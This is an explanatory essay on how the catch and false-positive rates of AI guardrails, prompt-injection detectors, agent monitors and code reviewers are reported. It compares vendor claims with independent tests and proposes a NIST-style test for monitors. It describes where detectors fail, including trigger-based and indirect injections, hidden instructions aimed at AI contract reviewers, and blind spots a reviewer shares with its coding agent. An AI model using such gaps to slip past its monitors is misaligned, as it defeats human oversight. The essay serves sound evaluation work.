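Guardrails screen a language model's inputs or outputs. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* gives results for a classifier that looks for attacks in prompts. Hugging Face has published figures for Meta's Llama Guard 4, which looks for harmful content. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports Meta's results for AlignmentCheck, the monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested.

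| What the claim reports | Product | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bare count | Codex Security | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days |
| A bare count | Aardvark | Ten entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities |
| A relative change, with no starting level | Codex Security | False positives down by more than 50% |
| A catch rate alone | Aardvark | 92% of known and planted vulnerabilities found |
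| The share of alerts that people acted on | OpenAI's code reviewer | 52.7% of comments led to a code change |
| Both error rates at one threshold | Llama Guard 4 | 69% caught, 11% false positives (English) |
| Both error rates at one threshold | AlignmentCheck | 83% caught, 2.5% false positives |
| A catch rate at a chosen false-positive rate | Prompt Guard 2 | 97.5% caught at 1% false positives |
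| A curve | OpenAI's code reviewer | Precision against catch rate, under different instructions |

Auto mode's 17% miss rate and 0.4% false-positive rate would go in the same group as Llama Guard 4 and AlignmentCheck.

### Aardvark's 92%

Aardvark reads a whole code repository, then checks each new commit (a saved change to the code). When it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger the vulnerability in an isolated environment. OpenAI tested Aardvark on repositories with known and deliberately added vulnerabilities, and it found 92% of them. OpenAI didn't publish how many vulnerabilities there were or how many false alerts Aardvark raised.

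Without the false-positive rate, a buyer can't tell what share of Aardvark's alerts would be correct. OpenAI's testing suggests that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. Suppose 1.2% of commits had a flaw for Aardvark to find, and it caught 92% of those flaws. About 92% of its alerts would be correct if it also flagged 0.1% of clean commits, but only 18% would be if it flagged 5% of them. Aardvark tries to trigger each flaw it finds, which makes a low false-positive rate plausible but could also cause it to drop real flaws that it fails to trigger.

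Trade publications changed the claim as they repeated it. SC Media's *New OpenAI Aardvark agent automates vulnerability management* calls the figure "92% accuracy", a term that would normally cover false positives as well. eSecurity Planet's *Aardvark* adds that the tool outperformed traditional scanners in both recall and precision, a comparison that OpenAI's announcement doesn't make.

By March 2026, OpenAI reported that false positives had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories. That could mean a fall from 80% to 39% or from 2% to 0.9%. OpenAI didn't publish a new catch rate. A stricter threshold would reduce both false positives and catches, so readers can't assume that the 92% catch rate from October still holds.

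OpenAI also reported that the 792 critical findings were equal to under 0.1% of the 1.2 million commits scanned, and took this to show that the tool finds serious problems "while minimizing noise to reviewers". A low alert rate does limit noise. Even if all 11,353 critical and high-severity findings were wrong, there would be fewer than one of these false alerts per 100 commits. But the alert rate doesn't measure how many of the findings were real.

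### Who pays for the false reports

Once a maintainer has reproduced and fixed a flaw, the software is safer, whatever the tool's false-positive rate. Misses also matter less than they do for a monitor that has to stop harmful actions, because a missed flaw leaves the software no worse than before. The ten CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures entries) in OpenAI's first announcement and the fourteen in its second are therefore good evidence that the tool finds real flaws. They would mislead only a team that took a clean scan as proof that its code was safe.

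False positives take up the time of whoever checks the reports. The checking time per real bug is the time per report divided by the precision. If each report takes 30 minutes to check, a tool with 90% precision requires 33 minutes per real bug, and one with 5% precision requires ten hours. A company that checks its own tool's findings spends this time itself and has a reason to reduce it. If it sends unchecked findings to an open-source project, the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check them.

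Maintainers told OpenAI that they were getting too many low-quality reports, not too few reports. OpenAI says it responded by sending only findings it was highly confident in. But it doesn't say how many reports it sent, how many the maintainers rejected or how long they spent on them. These numbers would show how much of the work a bug finder passes on to other people.

### Code reviewers that give up catches for precision

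Trębacz and colleagues argue that people stop using a noisy reviewer, after which it catches nothing. They therefore accepted a "modestly reduced" catch rate in return for fewer false alarms. In their formula, a comment is worth showing if

P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × false-alarm cost > 0

Rearranged, the lowest acceptable chance of being correct is

(checking cost + false-alarm cost) / (saving + false-alarm cost)

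Suppose a comment takes 15 minutes to check and a false alarm takes up another 15. If a bug would waste five hours later, the reviewer should comment when it is at least 9.5% sure. If the bug would waste 500 hours, 0.1% is enough. For a style fix that would save ten minutes, the formula gives 120%, so the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly correct. A reviewer that looks for both sabotage and ordinary bugs should therefore use a much lower threshold for sabotage than for ordinary bugs.

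OpenAI already uses different settings for different purposes. The automated checks it runs while training its coding models are meant to catch as many errors as possible, and false alarms matter less there because no person has to read them.

The curve for the code reviewer comes from varying its instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole repository and other special tools, had higher precision and a higher catch rate than GPT-5, so the gain can't come only from a change of threshold.

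The figures from daily use are harder to interpret. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, but that isn't the reviewer's precision. An author might ignore a correct comment because it is trivial, or accept a wrong one because Codex offers to make the change.

The test of the catch rate has verification bias, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, because it used only problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. On this set, the reviewer found a larger share of the problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex. Code authors also acted on a smaller share of its comments on Codex's code (46%) than on human code (53%). Trębacz and colleagues still conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. But the reviewer and the coding agent are the same underlying model, and any blind spot they share would not show up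 in either figure.

OpenHands measures its reviewer in a similar way. A language model lists the suggestions that the bot and people made on each proposed change, then checks which of them appear in the final code. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that authors adopted, and recall is the bot's share of all adopted suggestions. If authors adopted 60 suggestions from the bot and 40 from people, recall would be 60%. But if everyone had missed another 50 problems, the bot would have caught only 40% of the total. The bot also usually reviews first, so its recall includes obvious problems that a person would have found a few minutes later.

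OpenHands also reports that its mean time to merge a change fell by 58%. Speed matters to software teams, and Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review in its own projects was often measured in hours. But merging would also get faster if reviewers trusted the bot too much and stopped reading carefully.

### CriticGPT and the problems it invented

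OpenAI had studied the same trade-off earlier in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. Contractors then rated critiques without knowing who or what had written them, judging whether each critique caught the bug and whether it contained invented problems or nitpicks.

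CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The choice of bugs probably didn't favour the models, because the contractors were asked to insert bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three tries.

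However, the human critiques contained far fewer invented problems and nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues think people caught fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. A reviewer who mentions only the problems they are sure of is in effect using a high threshold. The models' higher catch rate therefore doesn't show that they were better than people at telling bugs from sound code.

CriticGPT's threshold was adjustable. A search procedure generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

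quality score + length bonus × number of passages criticised

A second model supplied the quality score. Raising the length bonus produced longer critiques, which included more real problems and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the bonus, which let them draw a trade-off curve.

Contractors also worked from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete, edit or add to. These human-AI teams caught about as many bugs as the model alone but invented fewer problems. Their results were better than any point on the models' curve, so the contractors helped distinguish real bugs from invented ones and didn't just make the critiques more cautious.

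Every answer in these tests contained a known bug, so they don't show how often CriticGPT flags good code. McAleese and colleagues came closer to measuring this when they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. CriticGPT's alerts were therefore about four times as likely to be right as a random pick, though reading the critique may have swayed some contractors.

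### Prompt Guard on Meta's test and on others

Meta's model card for Prompt Guard 2 gives the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate, as well as the AUROC. The figures come from a private test of English jailbreaks:

| Version | AUROC | Catch rate at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.995 | 88.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 0.998 | 97.5% |

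The first version's AUROC was already nearly perfect, but the large new version catches more than four times as many attacks at the same number of false alarms.

The model card also compares guardrails on AgentDojo, with each set so that the agent lost 3% of its useful work. The large Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2% of attacks, and a competitor from ProtectAI prevented 22.2%. Matching guardrails by lost work is a good method when they block actions, because their false positives stop the agent from doing useful work.

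Other researchers have since tested Prompt Guard 2 at about the same false-positive rate and got much worse results. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested it on injected instructions that depend on a trigger. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 47,611 examples from four benchmarks.

| Test | AUROC | Catch rate at about 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
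| Meta's English jailbreaks | 0.998 | 97.5% |
| Trigger-based injections | 0.954 | 52.7% |
| Lan and colleagues' mixture | 0.757 | 1.2% |

On the trigger-based injections, Prompt Guard 2 still did better than the detectors PIGuard (40.5%) and PIShield (13.4%). The comparison is slightly unfair to PIShield, because tied scores in many cases meant its actual false-positive rate was only 0.45%.

The 1.2% mostly results from testing Prompt Guard 2 on attacks outside its stated scope. About 86% of the attacks in the mixture came from a benchmark of indirect injections, which arrive in outside content. According to the model card, Prompt Guard 2 flags only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and Meta dropped a broader "injection" label because it wasn't useful in practice. Meta's product page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, says the models detect prompt injection and gives no error rates,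 so a customer could easily miss this limit.

At its default threshold, the large version caught 6.8% of the attacks in the mixture and flagged 10.0% of the harmless prompts, so flagging prompts at random would have worked better. Lan and colleagues found another case in which AUROC gave the wrong ranking. A GPT-5.5 judge had the highest AUROC, 0.897, but caught 8.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, while a commercial decision model called Jev had an AUROC of 0.871 and caught 12.5% at the same rate.

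A low false-positive rate can also mean that a guardrail hardly flags anything. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven guardrails on legal contracts with hidden instructions for an AI reviewer. The small version of Prompt Guard 2 had no false positives, but it was worse than chance at telling an altered contract from its original. The paper calls this "timidity rather than discrimination". Other guardrails flagged nearly everything, and none was better than a simple pattern rule on both error rates.

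*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) compared three tools for detecting attempts to extract a system's hidden instructions. LLM Guard caught every attack but had the highest false-positive rate, while Vigil had no false positives but caught fewer attacks.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guardrails on hard negatives, which were harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. One guardrail, Granite, had a false-positive rate of 1.8% on prompts with one such word and 10.6% on prompts with three.

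On an English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful cases, up from 65% for Llama Guard 3, and its false-positive rate fell from 14% to 11%. In other languages, both rates fell slightly, which a higher threshold for flagging could produce on its own. Because both rates are available, a buyer can work out the model's precision at a given prevalence. If its F1 of 61% comes from the same English test, about 16% of the test cases were harmful and about 55% of its alerts were correct. If only 1% of cases were harmful, about 6% of its alerts would be correct.

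AlignmentCheck's 83% catch rate held up in tests by Abbasi and colleagues, but its false-positive rate rose from 2.5% to between 3.8% and 31.3%. A buyer who checked only the catch rate would have concluded that Meta's results carried over to new data.

### The Workado case

A regulator can require companies to have evidence for their claims. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this with Workado, which advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Norwegian students built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT. Workado hadn't tested the model and took the accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text, but it sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing.

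The students had also tested the model on non-academic text, where its best accuracy was 74.5% and it caught 53.2% of the AI-written text. The FTC concluded that the detector would do "barely better than a coin toss" at identifying such text.

The FTC was right about the advertising but misread the 53% catch rate, and in its April 2025 press release it went further and called the figure an "accuracy rate". If both figures come from the same test and half of the texts were AI-written, the false-positive rate was about 4%, whereas a coin that flagged 53% of AI-written texts would also flag 53% of human ones. A 4% false-positive rate is still a serious problem if a school uses the tool to accuse students. If one essay in ten were AI-written, about four in ten alerts would be for honest work.

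Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order by three votes to none. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) lists the records it must keep, which include:

- the test data and the share of each class in it
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test
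- the reasons why the test data suits the expected use
- any statistical analysis, such as counts of the four possible outcomes.

The FTC could work out both error rates from these records, but customers can't, because the order doesn't require Workado to publish the evidence it must keep. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a duty to post a statement of the evidence online, but the order's provisions don't include one. This kind of enforcement also works best against false numbers. A claim such as "ten vulnerabilities found" may be true, so a regulator would have to argue that it misleads by implication.

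### Face recognition at a fixed false-match rate

Companies submit face-recognition algorithms to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which measures their error rates itself and regularly updates its reports. The *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) was the sixteenth edition.

A facial recognition algorithm that compares two photos can make a false match, by treating two people as one, or a false non-match, by failing to recognise the same person in both. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests of these algorithms, says accuracy can't be stated as a single percentage, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). NIST therefore compares algorithms by their false non-match rates at a fixed false-match rate, such as one in a million. Biometric Update reported that, at that rate, the best algorithms in 2020 missed 0.25% to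 0.35% of true matches in the visa and mugshot tests.

Fixing the false-match rate lets evaluators compare algorithms that score on unrelated scales. In slides by Grother, one company's algorithm gave a pair of photos a score of 6,803.72 and another's gave a score of 0.4118. Both were strong matches, with a false-match rate below one in two million. An older algorithm's score of 2,521 was a failed match.

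Vendors now advertise their NIST results. The American company ROC (2025) promotes its rank by false non-match rate at one false match in a million. Because NIST publishes everyone's results in this form, a vendor would gain little by advertising a catch rate alone.

### What a similar test for AI monitors would need

Harmless cases would be much harder to collect than NIST's non-matching pairs. NIST can pair any two photos of different people, so one photo each of 10,000 people gives about 50 million pairs, but each harmless agent session gives only one case. To compare monitors at a 0.1% false-positive rate, a tester might want 100,000 harmless sessions, so that each monitor falsely flags about 100. Most of these sessions would have to come from real work, which companies may not want to share. The tester could instead run the monitors inside each company and publish only the error rates.

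About 1,000 harmful cases would be enough to estimate a 90% catch rate to within roughly two percentage points. But people often disagree about whether an agent overstepped, so these cases would be harder to label than pairs of photos, which either show the same person or don't. The tester would need several people to label each difficult case and would have to publish how often they disagreed.

Vendors would have to supply monitors that give scores, not just verdicts. The tester would also have to fix what counts as one case (an action or a whole session), give every monitor the same information, and count a refusal to judge as an alert if the product would respond to it by blocking. The tester should report computing costs next to the error rates.

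Vendors should report results separately for each kind of work. NIST warns that a single threshold can give different error rates for different groups of people. Similarly, a threshold that gives a 0.1% false-positive rate on web development might give 2% on security research, where ordinary work looks like an attack.

The test cases would have to stay secret. That is difficult if a vendor's monitor runs only on the vendor's own servers, so the tester would then have to replace the cases after each round. Secret cases would still be fixed attacks, so red-teamers should also get the same amount of time in each round to attack each monitor, with its threshold held at the agreed false-positive rate.
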